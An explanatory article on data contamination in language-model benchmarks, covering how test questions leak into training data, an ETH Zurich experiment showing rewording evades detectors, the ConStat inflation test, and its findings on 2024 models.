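# SRI Lab at ETH Zurich: data contamination and the integrity of LLM evaluation

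## How test questions get into training data, and why detectors miss it

Data contamination is the presence of test questions in a language model's training data. Developers, customers and researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, contains grade-school math word problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Leaderboards rank models by these scores. Most benchmarks are public so that anyone can run a new model on them, but this also means their questions can end up in training data. A model that has trained on a question may reproduce the right answer from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same kind.

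The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab at ETH Zurich is Martin Vechev's research group in the Department of Computer Science. It studies the security and reliability of machine learning, especially large language models, and has worked on data contamination since 2024. In February of that year, a team from the lab showed in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) that a developer can train on test questions, benefit from it, and get past the detectors then in use.

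They worked with the older definition of contamination, which looks only at the data. A training dataset D counts as contaminated with a benchmark D′ if the two overlap at all, that is, if D ∩ D′ is not empty. For a single question x the condition is x ∈ D. Neither condition settles when two texts are the same question. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, a survey of 50 papers, build that choice into the definition: x is contaminated if the training data hold some x′ for which a function b(x, x′) returns 1, and each researcher decides whether b accepts only exact copies or paraphrases as well. The choice matters, because most detectors look for exact copies and reworded ones raise scores too. The definition also involves no score, so one leaked question in a thousand is enough to contaminate a benchmark. (The lab's later method,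 ConStat, starts from the other end and measures the inflation in the score.)

### Routes into the training data

The most obvious route is web scraping. Developers train models on text copied from much of the public web, where benchmark questions appear in code repositories, forums, blog posts and teaching material. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) contains 566 entries of evidence from 23 contributors, covering 42 training corpora and models. Many concern corpora built from web crawls, including 35 contamination reports for C4 and 32 for RedPajama v2, both widely used. The entries rest on different methods, and any overlap above zero counts, so they show how common leaks are but reveal little about how much leaks distort scores.

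OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more recent case. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects, so both the tasks and their solutions are on the public web. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identifier. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

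Questions also enter during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Ready-made collections of instructions and answers sometimes include benchmark questions, and so can text that a developer generates with another model. A researcher who runs a benchmark through a company's online service can also leak it, because the company receives the questions and may train on its users' conversations. Questions that enter in these ways are often variants of the originals, and Fu and colleagues describe variants as much harder to detect than copies.

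Variants are also common in scraped data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) searched the training corpus of Olmo, an open model family, for items with the same content as a test question but different wording. They found equivalents for 76% of the test set of CodeForces and all of that of MBPP, two programming benchmarks.

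Keeping a benchmark secret would block only some routes to contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts the routes by which countermeasure fails to stop them. A private test set stops the questions themselves from leaking. It doesn't help if the training data contain the published case reports from which an expert wrote the questions, the outcome of an event that a forecasting question asks about, or so many problems on the same template that a model can answer by pattern. A model with access to tools or the web can also find answers during the test.

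Then there is deliberate use. A high score brings attention and customers, and a developer who wants one can simply train on the test.

### Four kinds of model provider

Dekoninck and colleagues argued that research on detection had ignored this last possibility, and they sorted providers into four types by how they handle benchmark data. A proactive provider takes sufficient measures to keep the questions out of its training data. An honest but negligent provider does not include them on purpose but takes no effective measures to keep them out. An openly malicious provider trains on the questions to raise its score and makes no effort to hide it. An evasively malicious provider does the same but also alters its training or its data to escape detection. The types are not always distinct, and a provider with a reasonable but incomplete filter falls somewhere between the first two.

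The team then read what providers had published about their practices. Most, including the makers of GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, described no active decontamination, and the team judged that they were probably honest but negligent. The team found only three descriptions of preventive measures. The developers of GPT-3 and Platypus had removed overlapping benchmark questions before training. Google's PaLM team had filtered only for a "canary string", a unique marker that one benchmark's creators place in its files so that developers can exclude them. The lack of a description is weak evidence that a company did not filter its data, since some companies may filter without reporting it, and an outsider cannot tell them from those that do nothing.

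Disclosure had not improved much by the autumn of 2024. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found overlap information for nine. Developers had released the training data under open licences for four of these and had published statistics and methods for the other five. That October, Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on one leaderboard and found that no developer had disclosed the training corpus. In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues reported an audit of 41 documents, including evaluation papers and developers' releases, and none addressed all five of their routes. Their two outside coders often disagreed about individual items, so the finer percentages deserve caution.

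### What the detectors need and what they assume

Some detectors need the training data, some need the probabilities that the model assigns to words, and some need only the model's answers. Each also assumes that contamination will show up in a particular way.

The most direct check looks for text that appears in both the benchmark and the training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words, and for GPT-4, shared runs of 50 characters. Such a search requires the training corpus, which outsiders almost never have, so in practice providers check their own models. It also works only if a leaked question keeps its wording. A paraphrase or translation shares few long word sequences with the original, so the search misses it.

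Without the corpus, an investigator can look for unusual confidence on a question. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Training lowers perplexity on the training text, so an unusually low value might indicate a leaked question. A refinement called Min-K% averages only over the least likely tokens, on the theory that text the model wasn't trained on contains more tokens it rates as very unlikely.

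Perplexity-based detectors assume that a model has lower perplexity on familiar text than on unfamiliar text. This assumption mostly fails for pretraining, the huge first stage of training. Fu and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open models with known training data. On YouTube subtitles, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average perplexity was higher for texts in its training set (13.2) than for texts outside it (12.7). They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen new one, where 50% is guessing. All the measures scored near 50% on pretraining data, but on fine-tuning data the scores ranged from near 50% to 99.4%. Plain text on an easy subject also has low perplexity whether or not the model trained on it, so comparing texts on different subjects can detect the difference in subject instead of whether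 the model trained on them.

A third family of tests checks whether a model recalls a benchmark's name or order. An investigator may name a dataset and ask the model to produce its questions. This works only if the name and the questions appeared together in the training data, and data preparation often separates them. Oren, Meister and colleagues, in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order in which a benchmark file lists its questions. For most benchmarks that order is arbitrary, so a model that has not seen the file should rate a shuffled version about as probable as the published one. If it clearly favours the published order, it must have trained on the file. The method guarantees a limit on false alarms, which is rare in this field, but it is not very sensitive. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had deliberately contaminated, it found every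 test set that occurred ten or more times in the training data, but only about half of those that occurred two to four times. Developers who shuffle the data, as many do for ordinary reasons, remove the signal entirely.

The last approach compares the suspect model with a clean one. If the suspect model assigns a question a much higher probability than a comparable model that never trained on it, the difference suggests a leak. Clean reference models are hard to find, because models of similar size and quality have usually trained on much of the same web data. The result also depends on which reference model is chosen. Methods without a reference model need a fixed cut-off instead, and a cut-off that works for one benchmark can be useless on another.

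### The February 2024 experiment

To see how far a determined provider could cheat without being caught, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on data that included test questions. The questions came from GSM8K, seven subjects of MMLU, the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The team mixed half of each benchmark into a set of unrelated instructions, either once or five times, and held out the other half. Some runs used the original questions and others used reworded versions. The team compared the results with a Phi-2 fine-tuned on the unrelated instructions alone.

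| Test questions in the fine-tuning data | Average gain on the used half (points) | Average gain on the unused half (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, once | 22 | 8 |
| Original wording, five times | 43 | 11 |
| Reworded, once | 10 | 6 |
| Reworded, five times | 15 | 6 |

Rewording the test questions removes about two thirds of the benefit of cheating at five repetitions, but the remaining gain is still large by leaderboard standards. Accuracy on the half of GSM8K used in training rose from 25% to 46%. The team saw broadly similar results with Mistral 7B. GPT-2 XL, an older and weaker model, gained much less from reworded questions, perhaps because it lacks the capacity to carry an answer over from one wording to another.

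Detectors did poorly even when models had trained on the original test questions. The team set each detector to falsely flag 1% of the questions not used in training, then measured the share of used questions it caught. Guessing would catch 1%. When the original questions were repeated five times in training, plain perplexity did best, catching 21%, while Min-K% caught 20% and comparison with a reference model caught under 5%. No method caught more than 1.6% when the questions were reworded.

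Tests that judge a whole benchmark at once did little better. One of them, popular at the time among users of a public leaderboard, gives a score between 0 and 1 and flags contamination at 0.85. The uncontaminated Phi-2 scored 0.55 on GSM8K and 0.03 on ARC. After five rounds of training on the original questions, it scored 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.02 on ARC, so the test detected contamination only on GSM8K. Text-overlap checks flagged under 1% of heavily reworded questions, even with full access to the training data. A checker that uses a language model to compare meanings found between 12% and 50% of them, depending on the benchmark, but it also requires access to the training data.

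It is unclear how far this result carries over to ordinary models. Test questions made up 2% or 10% of the 25,000 fine-tuning examples, a much larger share than a stray web page would be in a corpus of trillions of words. The experiment shows what deliberate fine-tuning can do, but it did not measure how often people do it.

### Scores on the "clean" part

Many providers who find overlap between test and training data after training report a second score on only the questions their check did not flag. The GPT-4 and Llama 2 reports both include such an analysis. If the second score matches the score on the full test, the contamination looks harmless.

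The right-hand column of the table shows why that inference fails. The unused half contained no leaked question in any form, making it cleaner than any subset a real filter could produce, yet its score still rose by 6 to 11 points. The size of the gain depends on the benchmark. On GSM8K, with reworded questions repeated five times, the unused half went from 24% to 36%, while on MMLU it barely moved, from 42.5% to 44.7%. GSM8K's arithmetic word problems have much in common with one another, but Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that each MMLU question requires its own specific knowledge, so practice on one does not help with the next.

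Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded equivalents of test questions and saw accuracy on the benchmark's other questions rise by up to 22 points, and by 10 to 11 points when the share of such items matched what occurs in real corpora. The gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks. Much of the improvement is therefore specific to the test's format and recurring kinds of problem, rather than general ability, and a score on the remaining "clean" questions includes it in full.

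A text-overlap check also misses reworded copies of test questions, so the "clean" subset can include contaminated questions. Outsiders cannot correct for this because providers typically publish neither the training data nor the list of questions they counted as clean.

### Newer detectors

The strongest reported results since then belong to CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, developed it at NVIDIA and presented it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It exploits the way a model reacts to examples. If one places another question from the same dataset in front of an unfamiliar question, the example gives away something about style and format, and the model usually assigns the question a higher probability. If the model trained on the dataset, the example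 adds little and may disrupt the memorised sequence, so the probability tends to drop. For each item x, CoDeC computes

Δ(x) = average log-probability of x with the example − average log-probability of x without it,

and the contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. The developers treat scores above 80% as a strong warning, scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination, and the range between as ambiguous.

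On models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% to 89.6% for three older methods. These figures are for classifying whole datasets, which is easier than classifying single questions, as in the ETH experiment. The datasets may also have been easier to separate because the training data consisted of Wikipedia, code and scientific papers, while many of the unseen datasets were recent benchmarks, news and new e-books. A further experiment by Zawalski and colleagues partly addresses this concern. They fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% each time, whatever it had been before. Training on altered versions of MMLU also raised the score for the original, a case in which the older detectors failed.

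Because CoDeC also responds to related text, a high score does not prove that the benchmark itself was in the training data, as CoDeC's developers acknowledge. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and it fails completely on some models. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scores above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its chat training disturbs how it continues plain text.

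An independent test was less favourable to CoDeC. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran it and two other detectors on 25 models with documented training data, and then on several commercial families. Of 335 verdicts, 201 were correct. CoDeC's main failing was that it could not distinguish the data a model had trained on from the part of the same dataset that the developer had held back. On Pythia it flagged both parts every time, so it was right in half the cases. This is a serious limit for benchmarks. GSM8K, for example, has a training portion that developers may use and a test portion that they should not, and a detector that gives the same result for both cannot show whether anyone broke the rules. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend running CoDeC on many models with the same dataset and looking for outliers, but they regard open records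 of the training data as a sounder basis for trusting a score.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, also from ICLR 2026, presents evidence that most existing detectors can miss contamination in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

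## ConStat: measuring contamination by how much a score is inflated

In May 2024, three months after the evasion experiment, the SRI Lab proposed a test that looks for inflated scores instead of leaked questions. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) call a model contaminated if its score on a benchmark is higher than its results on comparable questions predict, whatever caused the inflation.

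### Why define contamination by its effect

ConStat gives four reasons for abandoning the older definition of contamination, which is based on whether test questions appear in the training data. First, people use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on real tasks, and finding a question in the training data doesn't show whether the score predicts this badly. Second, training data now include examples of almost every task, so it is unclear where ordinary training ends and contamination begins. Third, the older definition leaves out indirect routes. For example, a developer who trains fifty versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score has inflated that score without training on any test questions. Fourth, outsiders rarely have the training data, so a definition based on it is easy to get around.

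Later experiments support the first reason. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch, inserted benchmark questions into the data between 4 and 144 times, and held back 10,000 other questions for comparison. They measured training length in multiples of "Chinchilla", a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per model parameter. At 2 times Chinchilla, a 124-million-parameter model scored 18 points higher on questions it had seen 12 times than on the held-back ones. At 15 times Chinchilla, the difference was too small to detect. In another run, the team inserted all the questions early and then trained on fresh text. After about 5 more multiples of Chinchilla, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones.

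The effect also appeared in the larger OLMo-7B, where four copies of each question raised scores by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training. Bordt and colleagues estimate from its published training settings that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its data, though they could not test this directly.

Small leaks can still matter. A model with 774 million parameters, trained for exactly the Chinchilla length, gained 15 points from four copies of the test questions. Forgetting also requires new text, since part of the gap remained when the team kept repeating the same 100 million tokens. Test questions in fine-tuning data are therefore probably more harmful, because little new text follows them. The older definition doesn't distinguish a leak that adds 15 points from one that adds nothing.

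### The definition

Call the original benchmark D and the reference benchmark D_ref. A model M counts as δ-contaminated when

S_D(M) − H(S_Dref(M)) > δ.

S_D(M) is the model's score on the original benchmark, such as its percentage of correct answers, and S_Dref(M) is its score on the reference benchmark, a comparable set of questions. H, the hardness correction function, converts a score on the reference benchmark into the score expected on the original. The left side is the actual score minus the expected score. The investigator chooses the threshold δ, and at δ = 0 any inflation counts as contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues also use δ for the difference itself, which they call the contamination effect, and δ̂ for their estimate of it.

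Without H, a slightly harder reference benchmark would make every model look contaminated. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found an example when they reanalysed the ConStat team's released answers. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version than on the original. This gap was as large as the one for deliberately contaminated models.

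To correct for difficulty, the method uses a set of reference models, other models whose scores on both benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other. Formally,

H = F_D⁻¹ ∘ F_Dref.

F_Dref(x) is the share of reference models that score x or less on the reference benchmark. F_D⁻¹ takes a share and returns the score at that percentile on the original benchmark. If a model beats 70% of the reference models on the reference benchmark, its expected score on the original benchmark is the score that beats 70% of them there.

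H matches scores by rank, so the two scores in a pair may come from different models. Suppose models A, B and C score 40%, 50% and 60% on the reference benchmark, and 30%, 45% and 38% on the original. H maps 40% to 30%, 50% to 38% and 60% to 45%, even though B scored the 45%. The lab chose to match by rank because individual scores are noisy. In its simulations, pairing each model's own two scores raised too many false alarms once the reference models' scores contained noise. This is probably because noise flattens a curve fitted to individual models, which makes the expected score of a strong model too low.

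### Three types of contamination

The choice of reference benchmark determines which kinds of inflation the test can find. In their conference slides, Dekoninck and colleagues illustrate these kinds with a model that correctly answers "What is 5 + 5?"

| Type | Question the model then gets wrong | Reference benchmark the lab used |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | "Calculate 5 + 5." | The same questions, reworded by GPT-4 Turbo |
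| Sample-specific | "What is 7 + 3?" | About 1,000 new questions of the same kind, written by GPT-4 Turbo |
| Benchmark-specific | "What is 2 * 3?" | Another benchmark for the same task, such as MathQA for GSM8K |

The lab regards syntax-specific contamination as the worst type, because the model has memorised the wording and fails when it changes. Benchmark-specific contamination is the mildest and the hardest to interpret, since two benchmarks for the same task can differ in ways unrelated to leaks. For example, GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while MathQA requires it to choose an option with a single token, so a model that is good at written reasoning will do better on GSM8K even without contamination. The lab found no suitable second benchmark for MMLU, so it tested MMLU only for the other two types.

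To produce the new questions, Dekoninck and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo examples from the benchmark, varying the examples to get more diverse output. They then removed duplicates and questions too similar to the originals. They also checked about 100 questions per benchmark by hand. Among those for GSM8K, they found problems whose answers were not whole numbers and filtered out such problems. Generating all the reworded and new questions cost about $300.

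### The test, step by step

An investigator starts by scoring the reference models on both benchmarks. The lab used about 20 models from Meta, Microsoft, Google, Mistral and other developers, and up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. It also added a hypothetical model that guesses at random, which cannot be contaminated and fixes the low end of the curve.

The next step is to sort the scores on each benchmark from lowest to highest and pair them by rank. Plotting the pairs directly would give H as a jagged staircase, so ConStat fits a smoothing spline, a flexible curve that minimises

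Σₖ (yₖ − H(xₖ))² + λ ∫ H″(x)² dx.

Here xₖ and yₖ are the k-th lowest scores on the reference and original benchmarks. The first term penalises the curve's distance from the points, and the second penalises bends in the curve. The weight λ balances the two, and ConStat chooses it by cross-validation, which estimates how well the curve would predict points left out of the fit.

The curve then gives the expected score for the model under test. In the paper's illustration, two models each score 72% on the original benchmark. The first scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which the curve converts to an expected 37% on the original. Its contamination effect is therefore 72 − 37 = 35 points. The same calculation gives about 4 points for the second model.

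Differences like these could be due to chance, so ConStat repeats the calculation many times on randomly redrawn sets of reference models and questions, a technique called bootstrapping. Redrawing the models shows how much the result depends on which ones the investigator happened to choose, and redrawing the questions does the same for the questions. The 95% lower bound on the effect is

2δ̂ − q₀.₉₅,

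where q₀.₉₅ is the value that 95% of the redrawn estimates do not exceed. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, for instance, the estimate is 8.25 points and the published bound is 4.48, so q₀.₉₅ must be 12.02, since 2 × 8.25 − 12.02 = 4.48. The redrawn estimates exceed the original one by up to 3.77 points in 95% of cases. ConStat assumes that the original estimate may exceed the true effect by the same amount, and subtracts it.

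The p-value, which comes from the same formula, is the smallest error rate at which the lower bound still reaches the chosen threshold. For a threshold of zero, this is the share of redrawn estimates larger than 2δ̂. The first model in the illustration has a p-value of 0.01%, which is strong evidence of inflation, while the second has 30%, which is no reason for suspicion.

### Validation on deliberately contaminated models

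To check the method, the lab fine-tuned 70 copies of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, each on half of one benchmark (GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag or MMLU). It varied the learning rate, the number of repetitions, the other training data and the wording of the questions. It excluded nine models whose training had ended in a sudden jump in error. Of the 61 remaining models, 46 had trained on the original questions and 15 on reworded ones.

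ConStat detected syntax-specific contamination in 41 of the 46 models (89.1%) and sample-specific contamination in 60 of all 61 (98.4%). Min-K%, the best older detector, found 39 (84.8%) and 43 (70.5%), so ConStat's lead on syntax-specific contamination was negligible. The comparison gave Min-K% an advantage, because the lab set its cut-off using the half of the benchmark that the models had not trained on, which a real investigator could not identify. The only older method that needed no such tuning detected 21.7% and 16.4%.

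All 61 models were contaminated, so these percentages measure only missed cases, not false alarms. To check for false alarms, the lab simulated questions of varying difficulty and models of varying quality, and ran each scenario 1,000 times with an uncontaminated model under test. ConStat's p-values behaved roughly as they should, but simpler tests failed. Comparing the two scores directly raised false alarms when one benchmark was harder, and a test that assumed a linear relation between the scores failed when the relation was curved.

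The size of the estimates also held up well. The lab took the gap between a model's scores on the used and unused halves as the true effect, and its estimates tracked this closely across the fine-tuned models (r² = 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The GSM8K results show the pattern in more detail:

| Model and training on GSM8K | True effect (points) | Estimate from reworded questions | Estimate from new questions |
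|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original wording, five passes | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, reworded, five passes | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2, original wording, one pass | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama 2, reworded, one pass with other data | 20.7 | −4.5 | 25.7 |
| Phi-2, original wording, low learning rate | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The Phi-2 model in the last row is the only one of 18 GSM8K models that ConStat missed with new questions. Its estimate was too high for the other 17, and the average error over all 18 was 3.6 points. This may be because the unused half also gained from the training, as it did in the February experiment, which would make the gap between the halves understate the inflation. An error of this size matters for an effect of five points but hardly for one of 50.

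### What reworded questions miss

The negative numbers in the table come from models trained on reworded questions. These models do no worse when the wording changes, so a reworded reference benchmark cannot detect their contamination. Xiao and Cheng found the same with their own, simpler measure. Models trained on the reworded test scored 9 points lower on the original questions than on the reworded ones, after correction for difficulty, but 33 points higher on the reworded questions than on new ones.

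Comparing scores on original and reworded questions reveals only part of the inflation, even when the original wording has leaked. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) fine-tuned four models on the exact text of some GSM8K questions. Relative to questions that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on that text and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing originals with paraphrases would therefore miss about three quarters of the inflation, with an uncertainty range from half to all of it. In the ConStat experiments, among models that both comparisons flagged as contaminated, estimates of inflation from new questions were on average 2.28 times those from reworded ones.

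This limits what a reassuring result can show. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, compares 12 models' scores on original and reworded versions. Most models scored almost the same on both. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points lower on the reworded version, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. These results are good evidence that the models had not memorised the wording, but much weaker evidence that they had not trained on the problems.

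A drop on reworded questions does not prove a leak either. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorisation cannot explain. This problem affects ConStat less than it affects a question-by-question comparison, because random changes in both directions largely cancel in an average over 1,000 or more questions. A model unusually sensitive to one style of writing could still cause a false alarm.

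### Dependence on the reference models and questions

ConStat measures inflation relative to the reference models. If their scores are all inflated by ten points on a benchmark, a model whose score is also inflated by ten points appears uncontaminated. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge this and offer three replies. First, they test each reference model against the others and can remove any that stands out. Second, a contaminated reference model raises the expected score, which makes the test less likely to flag a model. Third, relative scores are enough for choosing between models or judging whether a new training method is an improvement.

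The first reply works for a few outliers but not for inflation that most models share. The second holds when the reference models trained on the original benchmark. If they trained on the reference benchmark instead, the expected score would be too low and clean models could look contaminated. This is a real possibility for benchmark-specific tests, where the reference benchmark is often public too. Some evidence supports the third. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by original and reworded scores and found a correlation of 0.997 between the rankings, or 0.972 with newly written questions. But a correct ranking does not help someone who needs to know whether a model can do a task at all.

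Some of the questions written by GPT-4 Turbo will have wrong answers in the answer key, but the lab argues that this affects all models equally and that H corrects for it. GPT-4 Turbo probably finds its own questions easier, so the lab considers the sample-specific test unreliable for that model. The same might apply to models trained on text from GPT-4, because they would do unusually well on the reference benchmark and the test would underestimate their inflation.

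Models stronger than every reference model are harder to judge, because there are no more ranks to match above the best reference score and the spline has to extrapolate. The random guesser fixes the bottom of the curve, but nothing similar fixes the top. Dekoninck and colleagues say that the reference models need not perform similarly to the model under test. In two of their five main simulation scenarios, the tested model's quality was two standard deviations above the reference average. By a rough calculation, it would have outranked all 20 reference models in about six out of ten runs, so the simulations do cover modest extrapolation. None put the tested model far above the rest, which is where a new frontier model would be if an investigator reused the lab's 2024 reference set. A current test would need current reference models, whose training data are just as hard to check.

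The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists the need for a defensible reference as ConStat's main limitation and describes ConStat's evidence as "statistical rather than causal". A large effect shows that a score is higher than the reference suggests, but not whether the developer cheated, scraped the benchmark by accident or picked the one of many model versions that happened to score highest.

### Similar questions: contamination or learning?

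A developer can also train on thousands of questions that resemble a benchmark without copying any of them. The model then also improves on new questions of that kind, and people disagree about whether this is contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues ran fine-tuning experiments on reworded equivalents of test questions, which they call "soft contamination". Their results show how much the answer can vary between benchmarks.

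On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on equivalents of half the questions. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. It stayed at about 28% on TrueDetective, a related set of mysteries, but this is only weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR, because guessing alone would score about 24% on TrueDetective. On the programming benchmark MBPP, training on equivalents of half the problems raised accuracy on the other half by 7 points. It also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on equivalents barely helped. Training on text that was only close in topic did not produce similar gains on MuSR, MBPP or ZebraLogic.

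ConStat would probably classify these cases differently. The MuSR gain extends to new questions of the same kind, so a sample-specific test should find little inflation, while a benchmark-specific test might find a lot. The MBPP gain carries over to another benchmark, so it looks much more like learning to program. Under this approach, an improvement counts as learning rather than contamination if it carries over far enough, and the investigator decides how far that is.

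Spiesberger and colleagues discuss an objection to their concern. Developers may aim to include every common task in the training data, and a model trained that way can be useful even if it generalises poorly beyond those tasks. They accept this, but reply that developers should then say openly that training and test data are no longer separate. They add that even very good interpolation between familiar examples may not be equivalent to handling unfamiliar ones. The objection is strongest for someone who wants a model to solve school arithmetic problems like those in GSM8K, and much weaker when people cite the same score as evidence of general reasoning ability. For that use, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it.

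## What the lab found in published models, from 2024 leaderboards to new exams

In May 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues applied ConStat to 41 published models. They tested each of the 20 reference models against the rest of that group. The other 21 models came from four model families (Qwen 1.5, Yi, InternLM 2 and StableLM 2) and from the top of a public leaderboard. Newer models have since replaced all 41, so the results now matter mainly as evidence of how inflated the scores of ordinary published models could be.

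### Inflated scores in the models of 2024

None of the reference models showed syntax-specific contamination, but some did worse than expected on new questions of the same kind. The table lists the sample-specific results the team counted as significant, starting with the reference models.

| Model | Benchmark | Score (%) | Estimated inflation (points) | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 39.04 | 8.25 | 4.48 |
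| Mistral 7B | HellaSwag | 83.65 | 3.14 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC-Challenge | 69.03 | 6.61 | 3.21 |
| Llama 2 70B (chat version) | HellaSwag | 85.55 | 3.37 | 1.29 |
| Yi 34B | ARC-Challenge | 63.99 | 5.00 | 2.12 |
| Yi 34B | HellaSwag | 86.15 | 6.51 | 4.40 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B (chat version) | GSM8K | 6.52 | 5.35 | 4.01 |
| StableLM 2 12B | ARC-Challenge | 59.47 | 4.61 | 1.59 |
| Experiment26-7B | GSM8K | 74.53 | 7.60 | 3.19 |
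| Mistroll-7B v2.2 | GSM8K | 74.53 | 7.34 | 3.05 |
| multi_verse_model | GSM8K | 74.68 | 7.20 | 2.65 |

Mistral 7B's inflation on GSM8K is about a fifth of its score. The small Qwen model scored very low, and by ConStat's estimate most of even that score was inflation, so a contaminated model can still perform badly. The Llama 2 result has some outside support, because Meta had itself reported contamination on HellaSwag.

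At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent tests of clean models would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. For the reference models, Dekoninck and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and compares the k-th one with 5% × k/m. Every result up to the last one that falls below its limit counts as significant. With 20 models, the first three limits are 0.25%, 0.5% and 0.75%. On HellaSwag, the p-values for Mistral 7B (0.24%) and Llama 2 (0.41%) fell below their limits, while the one for Llama 3 (1.01%) did not.

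For the other 21 models, the team listed every result with a p-value below 1%, seven in all. If all 21 models were clean, testing them on four benchmarks would produce about one false alarm on average. One of the seven results may well be spurious, most likely StableLM's, which has the highest p-value (0.68%).

The team removed Mistral 7B from the reference set, partly because a later version of the model gave similar results. It kept the two Llama models to avoid raising the false-alarm rate, although it considered both "highly likely" to be contaminated on several benchmarks. That is plausible for Llama 3, whose p-values on the other three benchmarks were 1%, 6% and 15%. For Llama 2, the corresponding values were 15%, 33% and 59%, which provide almost no evidence of contamination.

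### Picking the best of thousands

The last three models in the table were the top models with 7 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard on 4 May 2024, where the company Hugging Face ranked thousands of freely downloadable models. Their inflation on GSM8K is about 9 points in the paper's main text but 7.2 to 7.6 in its detailed results. The three models' scores are within 0.2 points of each other on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, so they are probably closely related and should count as one finding rather than three.

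Such inflation can occur without a leak. Suppose a leaderboard tests 1,000 equally good models on 1,000 questions, and each model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The highest score will be, on average, almost 5 points above 70%, but the model that achieved it will score about 70% on new questions. Real models are often related, which reduces the effect of chance, but developers can also select repeatedly. Many leaderboard models were "merges", which combine the weights of existing models, and their makers often chose the settings by benchmark score. Each round of selection can add to the inflation.

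Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection by leaderboard score may be the cause. Such selection would raise results on the leaderboard's own tests but not on others, and the models' scores fit that pattern. Compared with tests that the leaderboard did not include, their scores were inflated by about 22 points on ARC-Challenge, 29 on GSM8K and 13 on HellaSwag. However, training on the leaderboard's questions would produce the same pattern.

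### When a different format looks like contamination

Phi-2 showed the largest effect among the reference models, probably because of the test format rather than contamination in any ordinary sense. It scored 58.9% on GSM8K, 36.4 points above the score predicted from its MathQA result. On MathQA, unlike GSM8K, models could not write out their working. Microsoft had trained Phi-2 with a focus on reasoning, and such a small model can rarely do a multi-step calculation without writing anything down. It therefore lost much more from the change of format than the larger reference models did.

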